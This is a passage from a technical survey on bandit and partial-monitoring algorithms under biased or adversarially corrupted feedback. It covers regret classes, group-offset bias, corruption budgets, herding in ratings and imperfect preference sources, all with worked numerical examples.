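| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One arm is optimal under every outcome distribution | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, but not trivial | √n |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n |

No finite game has a worst-case regret of order n^0.6, for example. Bartók and colleagues proved the classification for outcomes drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and most of it for an adversary that fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first round. Their adversarial result left out games with an arm that is only ever tied for best, such as checking at c = ½. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed it with an algorithm that can use such arms. The rate for easy games originally included a logarithmic factor, which *An Information-Theoretic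 Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed.

The same classes appear in linear games, where rewards and feedback are both linear functions of an unknown vector. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves this for finitely many arms and random noise, up to logarithmic factors. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) proves the corresponding lower bounds when an adversary may change the vector between rounds.

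### Why costly information leads to n^(2/3)

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes games as easy when the learner gives up little reward to get information, and hard when it gives up a lot. A rough calculation for the spam filter shows how the amount given up determines the regret rate.

Let Δ be the difference between the average losses of the two labels. The filter needs about 1/Δ² checks to find out which label is better. If it does not find out, it may lose nΔ.

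With c = ½, a check adds only Δ/2 more regret than the better label. The checks therefore add about 1/Δ to the regret in total, ignoring constants. As Δ shrinks, this total grows, but the regret from choosing the wrong label, about nΔ over n rounds, falls. The worst case is where the two are equal, which gives Δ = 1/√n and a regret of order √n.

With c = 0.8, each check adds at least 0.3 to the regret, however close the two labels are. Together the checks add 0.3/Δ², which equals nΔ when Δ = (0.3/n)^(1/3). The regret is then of order 0.3^(1/3) × n^(2/3), or about 6,700 for a million messages, compared with 1,000 for the lower value of c.

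These are worst cases over Δ. If Δ stays fixed while n grows, and the outcomes are independent draws, regret grows logarithmically in both games. It is of order log(n)/Δ when a check adds little regret and log(n)/Δ² when a check adds a lot.

A game can be easy even when checking is expensive. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that answers each question with a weak language model or pays a fee of 1 to query a strong one. It learns whether the weak answer was right only if it queries the strong model. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 4. Querying is then worthwhile if the weak model is wrong more than 25% of the time. If the true rate is 24%, the expected loss from querying is only 0.04 higher than from using the weak answer. The game is easy because the informative arm is close to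 the best one whenever the decision is close. The paper also gives computationally efficient algorithms that reach the √n and n^(2/3) rates when the learner sees information about each question before choosing.

Setting prices is a hard game. Bartók and colleagues model a seller who learns only whether the buyer accepted the price. If the buyer accepts, the seller's loss is the extra amount the buyer would have paid; otherwise, the loss is a constant. Suppose the most a buyer will pay can be 1, 2 or 3, and a lost sale costs 2. If half the buyers would pay at most 1 and the other half at most 3, prices of 1 and 3 both have an average loss of 1, and a price of 2 has an average loss of 1.5.

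If these proportions shift slightly, either 1 or 3 becomes the best price. Every buyer accepts a price of 1, so the seller learns nothing from it. A price of 3 shows how many buyers would pay 3, but not how the others divide between 1 and 2. To find that out, the seller has to try a price of 2, which is about 0.5 worse than either 1 or 3.

### The affinity model as a game with 16 outcomes

Faw and colleagues construct the matrices for the case of two arms and yes-or-no rewards. An outcome consists of four binary values (X_1, X_2, F_1, F_2). X_i is 1 if a hire from group i would be good, and F_i is 1 if the panel would recognise a good hire from that group. The loss of arm i is 1 − X_i, and the feedback reveals only the product X_i F_i.

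Suppose an adversary chooses the outcome (0, 1, 0, 0) in every round. Arm 2 is then always right and arm 1 always wrong, but the product is zero for both arms. If the adversary instead always chooses (1, 0, 0, 0), arm 1 is right, but the product is still always zero. By the earlier argument from two worlds with identical feedback, any policy has regret of at least n/2 in one of the two cases.

Under the classification, the game is not globally observable, because when F_1 and F_2 are both zero, the feedback is constant while the difference between the losses can be −1, 0 or 1. The general theory therefore guarantees only linear regret, but the elimination algorithm achieves logarithmic regret in the affinity model when the horizon is long enough.

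Guarantees for independent, identically distributed outcomes do not apply either, because the learner's choices change the distribution of outcomes. With f(x) = x and initial counts of 1, choosing arm 1 once raises the probability that F_1 is 1 from ½ to ⅔, and lowers the probability for F_2 from ½ to ⅓. (For the same reason, the affinity model does not match an adversary that fixes every outcome in advance.)

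Even if the outcomes were independent and identically distributed, a guarantee based only on these matrices would be linear, because an environment that produces (0, 1, 0, 0) in every round also satisfies that assumption. The matrices omit the affinity model's requirement that the same function determine both weights.

### A constant offset for each group

Partial monitoring is more informative about distortion that adds a constant to the feedback. In the linear bandit of Gaucher and colleagues, each arm has a known vector x of d characteristics and belongs to a known group, z_x = +1 or z_x = −1. Choosing it gives the feedback

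Y = x·γ + z_x ω + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The true mean is x·γ, which lies between −1 and 1. The learner knows neither the vector γ, which determines how much each characteristic is worth, nor the offset ω.

Comparing arms from different groups requires an estimate of ω, and pulling only the good arms may not provide one. The table shows an example with two characteristics from the proof of Gaucher and colleagues' lower bound. World 1 has γ = (0.55, 0.45) and ω = −0.05, and world 2 has γ = (0.45, 0.55) and ω = 0.05.

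| Arm | x | Group | World 1: true mean | World 1: feedback mean | World 2: true mean | World 2: feedback mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Arms 1 and 2 each give feedback with the same distribution in both worlds, so choosing them never tells the learner which world it is in. Arm 3 has a true mean of zero whatever γ is, so its feedback is just the offset plus noise. The learner soon discovers that arm 3 is worse than arm 2, since they are in the same group. But it has to keep choosing arm 3, adding 0.55 to its regret each time, to find out which of the other two is better.

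In hiring, this would mean employing people the firm knows are unsuitable in order to measure how the panel's ratings differ between groups. If the panel could rate such candidates without the firm hiring them, the measurement would add no regret. This isn't possible in the model because the learner gets feedback only on the arm it chooses.

An algorithm that samples only potentially optimal arms can have linear regret here, because once it drops arm 3 it cannot compare arms 1 and 2.

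### The lower bound

Let ρ be the gap between arms 1 and 2, which is 0.1 in the table. The mean feedback from arm 3 is ρ/2 in world 1 and −ρ/2 in world 2, while the mean feedback from arms 1 and 2 is 0.5 in both worlds. Each choice of arm 3 therefore adds ρ²/2 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two worlds, and the other arms add nothing.

To distinguish the worlds, the learner has to choose arm 3 about 1/ρ² times, and each choice adds at least ½ to the regret. If it chooses arm 3 much less often, it has a substantial probability of favouring the worse of the other two arms, which adds regret of order nρ. With ρ = n^(−1/3), both amounts are of order n^(2/3). Gaucher and colleagues prove that on these arms every algorithm has regret of at least n^(2/3)/(8e) in one of the worlds, which is about 460 for a million rounds.

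The argument needs at least two characteristics. With only one characteristic x, the true mean of every arm is xγ for a single number γ, so the best arm is the one with the largest or the smallest x. If these two arms are nearly equally good, γ is close to zero, and all the other arms are nearly as good too. Trying any arm then adds little regret, so the game is easy and the worst-case regret is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors.

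### Fair Phased Elimination

Gaucher and colleagues propose an algorithm that compares arms within each group and measures the offset separately. It works in phases, and the required precision ε starts at 2 and halves from one phase to the next. As long as both groups remain, each phase has four steps:

1. In each group, sample the remaining arms until the mean feedback of every one is known to within ε, with high probability. The algorithm divides the samples between the arms so that the largest variance is as small as possible.
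2. Drop any arm whose estimated feedback is more than 3ε below the highest in its group.
3. Estimate ω to within ε from a separate set of samples, which may include arms that the learner has already dropped. The algorithm chooses the combination with the lowest estimated regret.
4. Subtract the estimated offset from the feedback. If the best arm of one group is then at least 4ε ahead of the best arm of the other, drop the other group.

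Once only one group is left, the offset no longer matters and the algorithm continues with the first two steps.

If the best arms of the two groups are almost equally good, identifying the better group could add more regret than it prevents. Before step 3, the algorithm therefore checks whether ε is at most (κ log(n)/n)^(1/3), where κ is the estimated regret of measuring ω with variance 1. If so, it chooses the apparent best of the remaining arms until the horizon ends. At this threshold, further measurement would add regret of about κ log(n)/ε², which equals the nε that the learner might lose by committing to the wrong arm.

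### How difficult it is to measure the offset

For large n, the worst-case regret of Fair Phased Elimination is at most of order

κ_*^(1/3) × n^(2/3) × log(n)^(1/3),

where κ_* is the number of rounds needed to estimate ω with variance 1, apart from rounding. The lower bound generalises to κ_*^(1/3) n^(2/3)/(8e) for suitably chosen sets of arms. On those sets, the two bounds differ by only a constant and the factor log(n)^(1/3). An earlier algorithm, from *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020), also achieves n^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, but its bound contains an additional factor of √d.

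κ_* depends on how well the characteristics predict an arm's group. Take a plane through the origin with one group on each side, and let r be the distance of the nearest arm from the plane divided by the distance of the farthest. If r is as large as any such plane allows, then

κ_* = ((1 + r)/(1 − r))².

If no plane separates the groups, κ_* is 1. It is also 1 in the example above, because arm 3 is at the origin, so choosing it once gives an estimate of ω with variance 1.

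If arm 3 instead has characteristics (−0.5, 0), its feedback mean becomes −0.5γ_1 − ω, where γ_1 is the value of the first characteristic. The learner can no longer estimate the offset from arm 3 alone and must also use arm 1, whose feedback mean is γ_1 + ω. Adding arm 1's feedback to twice arm 3's gives −ω on average. The best division is one third of the samples on arm 1 and two thirds on arm 3, and the learner then needs nine rounds to estimate the offset with a variance of 1. With r = ½, the formula also gives κ_* = 9, so the factor κ_*^(1/3) in the regret bound is about 2.1.

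As arm 3 approaches (−1, 0), κ_* grows without limit. At (−1, 0), arm 3's mean feedback is the negative of arm 1's, so it provides no new information and the game is hopeless. The same would happen in hiring if every candidate from one group had attended one school and every candidate from the other group had attended another, because the learner could not separate the value of the school from the panel's prejudice.

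### When the offset makes no difference

The n^(2/3) rate applies when the best arms of the two groups are very close. For fixed gaps, Gaucher and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

max(d/Δ_min, κ(Δ)/Δ_≠²) × log(n).

Here Δ_min is the smallest positive gap, Δ_≠ is the gap between the best arms of the two groups, and κ(Δ) is the lowest regret at which the learner could measure ω with variance 1. (The exact bound increases small gaps slightly when it calculates κ.)

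The first term is the usual regret of a linear bandit with d characteristics. In world 1 of the table, it is 2/0.1 = 20. Measuring the offset with variance 1 requires choosing arm 3 once, so κ(Δ) is 0.55 and the second term is 0.55/0.1² = 55. Most of the regret therefore comes from measuring the offset. Halving the gap between arms 1 and 2 would double the first term and roughly quadruple the second.

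The offset matters much less if one group contains all the good arms. Suppose the two best arms are in the same group and differ by 0.01, while the best arm of the other group is worse by 0.4. With the same κ(Δ), the first term is 200 and the second only about 3. A rough estimate of ω is enough to exclude the weaker group, and the remaining problem is as hard as it would be without bias. For some sets of arms with at least four characteristics, Gaucher and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant.

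Neither bound depends on the size of the offset ω. The learner has to estimate ω precisely enough to compare the best arms of the two groups, and this takes the same number of observations whether ω is 0.1 or 10.

### Assuming that the groups are equal on average

In the model of Schumann and colleagues, each arm has its own unknown coefficients instead of a vector γ shared across groups. These coefficients determine how the arm's reward depends on the information available in each round. The bias against a group can depend on that information too. The groups are linked only by the assumption that their average true rewards are equal.

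A simplified example with constant rewards shows how this assumption replaces the shared γ. The average feedback is 0.3 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. If the true averages are equal, the bias against group 1 must be 0.3, and the learner can add it back.

| Arm | Group | Feedback mean | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

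Arm 3 has the highest feedback, but arm 1 is best after correction. The correction depends on the feedback from all four arms, so the learner has to keep sampling arms 2 and 4 even when they are known to be worse.

The algorithm of Schumann and colleagues does this by choosing an arm at random with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, or about 15,000 times in the first million rounds. In the other rounds, it chooses the arm with the highest upper confidence bound after correcting for the estimated bias. They prove an upper bound on regret of order n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, but no lower bound. The example suggests that this rate is unavoidable under their assumption, because when arms 1 and 3 are nearly tied, the learner can compare them only by sampling arms that are worse by a fixed amount.

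If the groups are not equal, the correction can cause linear regret. Suppose the feedback in the table is unbiased, so that arm 3 is the best, with a true mean of 0.7. A learner that adds 0.3 to group 1 settles on arm 1 and loses 0.2 per round. Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem because their model allows the groups' averages to differ. The model assumes instead that each characteristic is worth the same in both groups.

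Schumann and colleagues also tested their algorithm on household incomes in the Philippines, grouping households by the sex of their head. Households headed by women often had higher incomes in these data, which they attribute mainly to the large number of Filipino women working abroad. If they are right, the income difference is real, and the algorithm's correction changes what the learner maximises instead of removing an error from the feedback. The experiment could not test the assumption that the groups are equal, because it had no separate measure of true reward.

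## When the total distortion is limited

Learning is also possible if the amount of distortion is limited instead of its form. The distortion can differ between arms, change from round to round and even be chosen by an adversary, as long as its total over all n rounds stays within a distortion budget C. The best algorithms then have the usual regret for unbiased feedback plus a term of order C, so their regret is sublinear in n whenever C is.

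Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced this model with click fraud in mind. A competitor's bot can trigger an advert repeatedly without ever clicking on it, which makes the advert look unpopular, although most of the data still come from real users. In each round, every arm generates a reward between 0 and 1, and the adversary may change any of them. The learner then chooses an arm and sees the altered reward. The adversary knows the history and the probability of each choice, but not the choice itself. Write X_i(t) for the true reward of arm i in round t, and Y_i(t) for the feedback it would give. The budget condition is

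Σ_t max_i |Y_i(t) − X_i(t)| ≤ C.

For a biased panel, one can count the change in the mean instead, because the algorithms already allow for noise around it.

### Why regret of order C is unavoidable

Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the adversary uses up its budget by reporting 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner sees only zeros in those rounds, whichever arm is better. Lykouris and colleagues point out that it can therefore do no better than guess, and its regret is C/2.

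A smaller gap does not reduce the damage. If the means are 0.6 and 0.5, hiding the difference uses only 0.1 of the budget C per round, so the adversary can continue for 10C rounds. A learner that guesses will choose the worse arm in half of those rounds on average and lose 0.1 each time, so its expected regret is again C/2.

### Algorithms that tolerate distortion

Standard algorithms can fail even when the total distortion is tiny. An elimination algorithm drops arms after a number of trials proportional to log(n), so an adversary that alters only those early trials can make it drop the best arm for good.

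A learner that knows C can add C/m to each arm's margin, because distortion shifts the average of m observations by at most C/m. It then drops an arm only when that arm's average is below the highest average by more than the sum of the two arms' margins. If we ignore noise, the learner drops an inferior arm by the time C/m has fallen to Δ/4, which takes 4C/Δ trials of that arm. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about 4C in total, whatever its gap.

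If C is unknown, the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs about log(n) copies of elimination in parallel and uses copy ℓ in each round with probability 2^(−ℓ). The seventh copy is used in one round out of 128 on average, so for C = 100 it receives less than one unit of distortion on average. When a copy drops an arm, all lower-numbered copies drop it too. But a higher-numbered copy may need about C/Δ² rounds to identify an inferior arm, and the lower-numbered copies may keep choosing that arm until then. The arm therefore adds regret of order C/Δ, which grows by another factor of K in the general bound.

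*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced this multiplicative term with an additive one. Its algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length, chooses arms less often if they looked worse in the previous epoch, and ignores all older data. If the adversary uses C_m of its budget in an epoch of N_m rounds, the averages shift by at most about 2C_m/N_m. The learner may then favour an arm that is worse by roughly this amount, but only for the next epoch, so the resulting regret is of order C_m × N_(m+1)/N_m.

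In BARBAR, an epoch's length depends on how good the arms appear, so an epoch can be up to 4K times as long as the previous one. This puts a factor of K in the regret bound. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes that factor by fixing the epoch lengths in advance, with each epoch between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before. The rounds left over in each epoch go to the arm that appears best. The algorithm does not need to know C or the horizon.

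The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column is for ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and C = 100.

| Algorithm | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | KC × Σ 1/Δ_i | 90,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | KC + Σ 1/Δ_i | 1,090 |
| Hu and Chen | C + Σ 1/Δ_i | 190 |

The sum in Hu and Chen's bound has a factor of log²(n). They list two other algorithms with a factor of only log(n), but these must solve an optimisation problem in every round. An added term of order C is now the standard benchmark for such algorithms, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026).

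Some papers measure regret on the altered rewards instead of the true ones. Lykouris and colleagues do so for their main results, and note that switching to true rewards changes the outcome by at most order C, though this can be most of the regret. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) proves that distortion adds only about √(CR) to regret on the altered rewards, where R is the bound without distortion. For C = 10,000 and R = 100, the added regret is about 1,000, ignoring constants, while the regret in true reward can be 5,000. When regret is measured on the altered rewards, a learner incurs no regret by choosing either of two arms that the adversary has made look equal.

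### An adversary that sees the choice first

An adversary can do more damage if it sees the learner's choice before altering the feedback, because it then uses its budget only on the chosen arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proves that such an adversary can force regret of order KC when n is larger than KC.

To see where the factor K comes from, suppose one of ten arms has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and C = 100. An adversary that has to act before the learner chooses can make the good arm look like the others for 100 rounds, and a learner that guesses loses about 90. An adversary that acts after the choice uses up distortion only when the learner chooses the good arm. If the learner spreads its choices evenly, the distortion lasts about 1,000 rounds, and the learner loses about 900.

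A learner that knows C can still achieve regret of order Σ log(n)/Δ_i + KC by widening its margins as before. Not knowing C is a much bigger handicap here, because an algorithm with logarithmic regret tries apparently bad arms only about log(n) times. An adversary that lowers the best arm's feedback on those occasions can force linear regret with total distortion of order log(n). Wang and colleagues give an algorithm for unknown C with regret of order √(Kn) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. Its guarantee becomes linear in n once C is of order √n.

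Randomising also protects the learner less against an adversary that acts after seeing the choice. EXP3 divides the observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm, so if the probability is 0.01, one unit of distortion shifts the estimate by 100. An adversary that acts before the choice cannot exploit this, because the learner sees its change only 1% of the time, but one that acts afterwards can save its budget for the rounds in which the learner chooses that arm.

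*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) solves this problem for linear bandits whose reward function may change every round. Its estimates limit the influence of each observation without depending on the inverse probability. With d characteristics per arm and a known budget, the regret is of order √(dn log(K)) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound of order dC shows that the second term is necessary. The best earlier bound had √(d³n) as its first term. For infinite sets of arms, Di and Gu obtain d√n + dC, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

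### Weights that approach 1

A panel's weights depend on the past but not on the choice the learner is about to make, so the weaker adversary can represent them. In round t, the feedback mean of arm i is too low by μ_i(1 − W_i(t)). If every weight is 0.9, the budget must grow in proportion to n, which is consistent with the linear regret that constant unknown weights can cause.

Now suppose the bias fades, perhaps because the assessors receive training, and every weight in round t is at least 1 − t^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1. With true means of at most 1, the total distortion is at most

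Σ t^(−a) ≤ n^(1−a)/(1−a).

For a million rounds, this is about 42,000 if a = 1/4 and 2,000 if a = 1/2. The budget is sublinear, so Hu and Chen's algorithm has sublinear regret even though the learner does not know the weights, which may differ between arms.

In the worst case over all gaps, regret can be of order n^(1−a). Constant weights between 1 − n^(−a) and 1 satisfy the condition in every round. For weights between w and 1, the earlier bound is (1 − w)n/2, which equals n^(1−a)/2 when w = 1 − n^(−a).

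For a fixed gap, however, the problem is much easier than the budget suggests. With a = 1/2 and a gap of 0.1, the distortion is below the gap after 100 rounds, and from then on the feedback means are in the right order. A learner that knows a can run elimination with m^(−a)/(1−a) added to each margin, which covers the largest possible distortion in an average of m observations. This extra margin becomes small compared with the gap after a number of rounds that does not depend on n, so the regret is logarithmic.

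### What the budget misses in the affinity model

In the affinity model with f(x) = x, the shares add up to 1, so in every round at least one arm has a share of at most 1/2. That arm's feedback mean is too low by at least half its true mean. The total distortion C over n rounds is therefore at least n/2 times the smallest true mean, whatever the learner does. For true means of 0.8 and 0.4 and a million rounds, C is at least 200,000. A regret bound of order C is then too large to be useful, although elimination achieves logarithmic regret over long enough horizons.

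The budget approach still fails when distortion is counted only on the arm the learner chooses. If the learner alternates between these two arms from equal initial counts, their average feedback is about 0.4 and 0.2. After the learner has chosen each arm m times, the total distortion on the chosen arms is about 0.6m, so each margin has to be at least 0.6. The averages differ by only 0.2, so the learner never drops either arm.

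The budget counts all shrinkage as distortion, even when it affects both arms equally and leaves their order unchanged. Counting only the difference between the weights gives a much smaller total. If the learner alternates between the arms from initial counts of 1, the differences add up to about 1.7 over 1,000 turns of each arm, while the distances of the weights from 1 add up to about 1,000. The proof for elimination works because it limits the differences.

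In the model of Gaucher and colleagues, assuming a structure for the bias again gives a better guarantee than only limiting its total. A constant group offset of 0.05 adds up to a total distortion of 0.05n over n rounds, but regret of order n^(2/3) is still possible because the groups share the same linear function.

### A small error in every round

A reward model is ε-misspecified if its error is at most ε in every round, which corresponds to a budget of εn over n rounds. Such errors can reverse the order of two arms only if their gap is at most 2ε. If the errors stay constant across rounds, a standard algorithm therefore settles on arms that are at most 2ε worse than the best.

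Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*, study misspecification in a feedback graph, where choosing one arm also provides an estimate of its neighbours' rewards, each with an error of up to ε. They prove that a version of UCB has regret of order

√(αn) + εn,

up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the size of the largest set of arms that contains no two neighbours. If every arm is a neighbour of every other, α is 1, and the first term no longer depends on the number of arms.

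Their application is a platform that offers one price to a seller and another to a buyer, keeps the difference, and learns only whether both accepted. Each pair of prices is an arm. The platform can choose ε by deciding how much effort to put into measuring how acceptance rates differ between neighbouring pairs. It first makes a rough estimate of all acceptance rates, with an error of about η, and excludes pairs that are clearly bad. Ignoring logarithmic factors, there are then three main sources of regret:

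- Measuring the differences to within ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds, each of which loses about η, for a total of η/ε³.
- The graph has α of order 1/η², so the first term of the regret bound is √n/η.
- The remaining error adds εn.

All three are of order n^(7/10) when ε = n^(−3/10) and η = n^(−1/5). The best earlier bound was n^(3/4).

### Several imperfect sources of preferences

Extra sources of feedback reduce noise but don't necessarily reduce distortion. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, M sources, such as human annotators or learned reward models, each report whether they prefer the learner's behaviour or that of a fixed reference policy in each of n episodes. For every source, the differences between its preference probabilities and those of an ideal judge add up to at most ω.

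If the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret over n episodes with M sources is of order √(n/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward function. Adding sources shrinks only the first term, and a lower bound shows that both terms are unavoidable. With 10,000 episodes, the two terms are equal at ω = 50 for four sources and at ω = 10 for 100 sources. When ω is well above that level, adding more sources barely reduces regret.

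The lower bound for ω uses two actions. The ideal judge prefers one to the reference with probability ½ + ω/n, and the other with probability ½. Every source instead gives its feedback by tossing a fair coin. This differs from the ideal judge by at most ω/n per episode, so each source stays within its budget. The learner cannot tell which action is better, however much feedback it gets, and its regret is at least ω/2 in one of the two possible cases.

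Treating the reports as unbiased can lead to much higher regret. The paper constructs a case in which a standard optimistic algorithm has regret of order ω√n, up to logarithmic factors, because its confidence intervals allow only for noise. For 10,000 episodes and ω = 10, that is about 1,000 instead of 10. The paper's own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons for which its estimates were uncertain at the time of collection. It needs an upper limit on ω, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher.

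If the learner must also learn how its actions affect the environment, a further term of order √n appears. Adding more sources does not reduce this term, because they all give feedback on the same episode.

### Biased historical data

The learner can do much better when only its old data are biased and it sees true rewards from now on. For example, a company launching a product in Singapore might have sales data from the United States. It can always ignore those data and run UCB, so the bias never forces linear regret. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) ask whether the company can benefit from the old data without risking more regret than UCB.

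Without a limit on the bias, a policy cannot reliably use historical data to improve on UCB. Cheung and Lyu show this with two problems that have identical historical data, which suggest that arm 1 is slightly better. This is true in the first problem, but arm 2 is better in the second. A policy that improves substantially on UCB in the first problem has to choose arm 2 very rarely. In the second problem, it therefore collects too few new observations of arm 2 to detect that arm 2 is better, and its regret grows faster than √n. This holds even with unlimited historical data.

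If the learner knows that each arm's old and new means differ by at most V, it can use Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB. This calculates two upper confidence bounds for each arm and uses the lower one. The first bound uses only new data. The second pools old and new data and widens its margin by V times the fraction of that data that is old.

For instance, suppose an arm has 10,000 old observations, V is 0.05 and the logarithmic factor in the margin is 20. After 100 new observations, pooling the old and new data reduces the margin from about 0.45 to about 0.09. After 10,000 new observations, pooling increases the margin from about 0.045 to about 0.057, so the algorithm ignores the old data if the averages are similar. If the learner never saw true rewards, a bias of up to V in every round could force regret of order Vn.

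## Ratings, choices and comparisons made by people

A distortion budget treats all errors alike. When the feedback comes from people, the errors follow patterns, and these patterns can determine whether sublinear regret is possible.

### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

People tend to agree with the ratings they can already see, which is called herding. In a field experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a forum post was more likely to receive upvotes if the platform had given it one at the start. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, study how herding affects regret. In each round a user tries the chosen arm i and has a good experience with probability μ_i. The learner sees only whether the user's rating is positive.

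Let ρ be the fraction of the arm's earlier ratings that were positive. In the avg-herding model, the next rating is positive with probability F(μ, ρ). The function F is the same for every arm, strictly increasing in μ and non-decreasing in ρ. A simple example is

F(μ, ρ) = wμ + (1 − w)ρ, with w between 0 and 1.

As ratings accumulate, the average rating ρ settles at a point where F(μ, ρ) = ρ. In the simple example this point is μ, so herding does not bias the average in the long run, but it does slow its convergence. The expected error after k ratings shrinks only as k^(−w), so with w = 1/4, reducing an early error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many ratings.

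Tang and Ho prove that regret can be sublinear if the learner knows F and the slope of F in ρ is always below 1. Their version of UCB solves F(μ̂, ρ) = ρ to estimate each true mean, and uses margins that allow for the slow convergence. In the simple example its regret is at most of order

Σ Δ_i (log(n)/Δ_i²)^c, where c = max(1, 1/(2w)).

For w of at least 1/2, this is the usual logarithmic rate. For w = 1/4, it is log²(n)/Δ³ for each inferior arm.

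The slower rate comes from relying on the average rating. A calculation not in the paper shows that a learner could instead correct each rating separately. If X is the rating, 1 or 0, then (X − (1 − w)ρ)/w has mean μ whatever the earlier ratings were, and its variance is at most 1/(4w²). The regret per arm is then of order log(n)/(w²Δ), so with w = 1/4 it is 16 times the usual regret but still logarithmic.

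When the slope is below 1, average ratings eventually rank the arms correctly even if the learner does not know F, because an arm with a higher true mean μ settles at a higher average rating ρ. With a steeper function, the same arm can settle at one of several average ratings. For example, if F(μ, ρ) = 0.2μ + 0.8(3ρ² − 2ρ³), an arm with a true mean of 0.5 settles at either 0.15 or 0.85, depending on its early ratings, while an arm with a true mean of 0.4 can settle at 0.78. The average ratings may then stay in the wrong order forever, but a learner that knows F can still work out both true means from them.

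### When herding grows with the number of ratings

Users may also trust a long history more than a short one. In Tang and Ho's beta-herding model, a user treats the k earlier ratings as evidence and counts their own experience as m further ratings. The next rating is positive with probability

(mμ + kρ)/(m + k).

For m = 10, the user's own experience has a weight of 1 in the first rating, 0.5 after 10 ratings and 0.01 after 990.

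In this model, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Tang and Ho prove this using Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. The information about μ in each new rating falls so quickly that the total stays bounded, however many ratings the learner collects. The effective sample size is also bounded. For m = 10, the squared weights add up to only about 10.5 over infinitely many ratings.

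The average rating still converges, but to a random number. Tang and Ho show that this number has a beta distribution with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1). Given this number, the ratings behave like independent tosses of a coin with that probability, so they contain no further information about μ. Infinitely many ratings therefore give only as much information about μ as a single draw from the beta distribution, which is about as accurate as the average of m + 1 honest ratings.

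When two arms have true means of 0.6 and 0.4 and m = 10, the worse arm has the higher average rating 17% of the time, even after infinitely many ratings of both. Swapping the two means gives a second problem. Averaged over the two problems, every policy chooses the wrong arm at least 17% of the time, so its regret in one of them is at least 0.035n over n rounds, or about 35,000 over a million rounds.

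No sampling schedule helps here because every choice permanently lowers the arm's weight, whereas in the affinity model of Faw and colleagues the learner can raise an arm's weight by choosing it more often.

Tang and Ho give police patrols as an example. Officers may stop more people in an area with many past reports, which produces more reports. If the reports follow the beta-herding model, the police cannot learn the true crime rates from them, however long they patrol.

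A platform can prevent herding by hiding earlier ratings, if users who see no history rate honestly. Tang and Ho propose hiding them from the first n^α of n users, running UCB on those users' ratings and then committing to the arm UCB chose most often. The regret is at most of order n^(1−α/2), up to logarithmic factors. With α = 2/3 and a million users, the platform hides the history from 10,000 of them, and the bound is of order n^(2/3). The bound does not include whatever those users lose by not seeing ratings.

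### Biased ratings and biased comparisons

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, examine whether comparisons work better than scores. Their setting is offline, so the learner receives a fixed set of judgements and cannot collect more. They therefore measure suboptimality instead of regret. Suboptimality is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one the learner chooses.

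In one rating model, an arm with true reward r receives ratings with mean h(r), where h is an unknown increasing function. Individual ratings are noisy, but the mean ratings rank the arms correctly. For example, h(r) = r² describes people who rate mediocre options too harshly. True rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 then become mean ratings of 0.04 and 0.01, so the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03.

With this function, the suboptimality of the standard algorithm they analyse can be of order n^(−1/4), even if the data cover every arm equally. When the noise has a fixed size, an average of n ratings has an error of about 1/√n, but an arm with reward r has a mean rating only r² above that of an arm with reward zero. The learner can therefore miss the better arm unless r is above n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this threshold is 0.1 for 10,000 ratings, compared with 0.01 for unbiased feedback.

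Heavy-tailed noise can do more harm. If the data include only a few ratings of some inferior arms, one of those arms may have a very high average by chance. Ji, Wang and colleagues prove that the suboptimality may then stay constant as n grows, because the algorithm is given the variance of the noise but not its shape.

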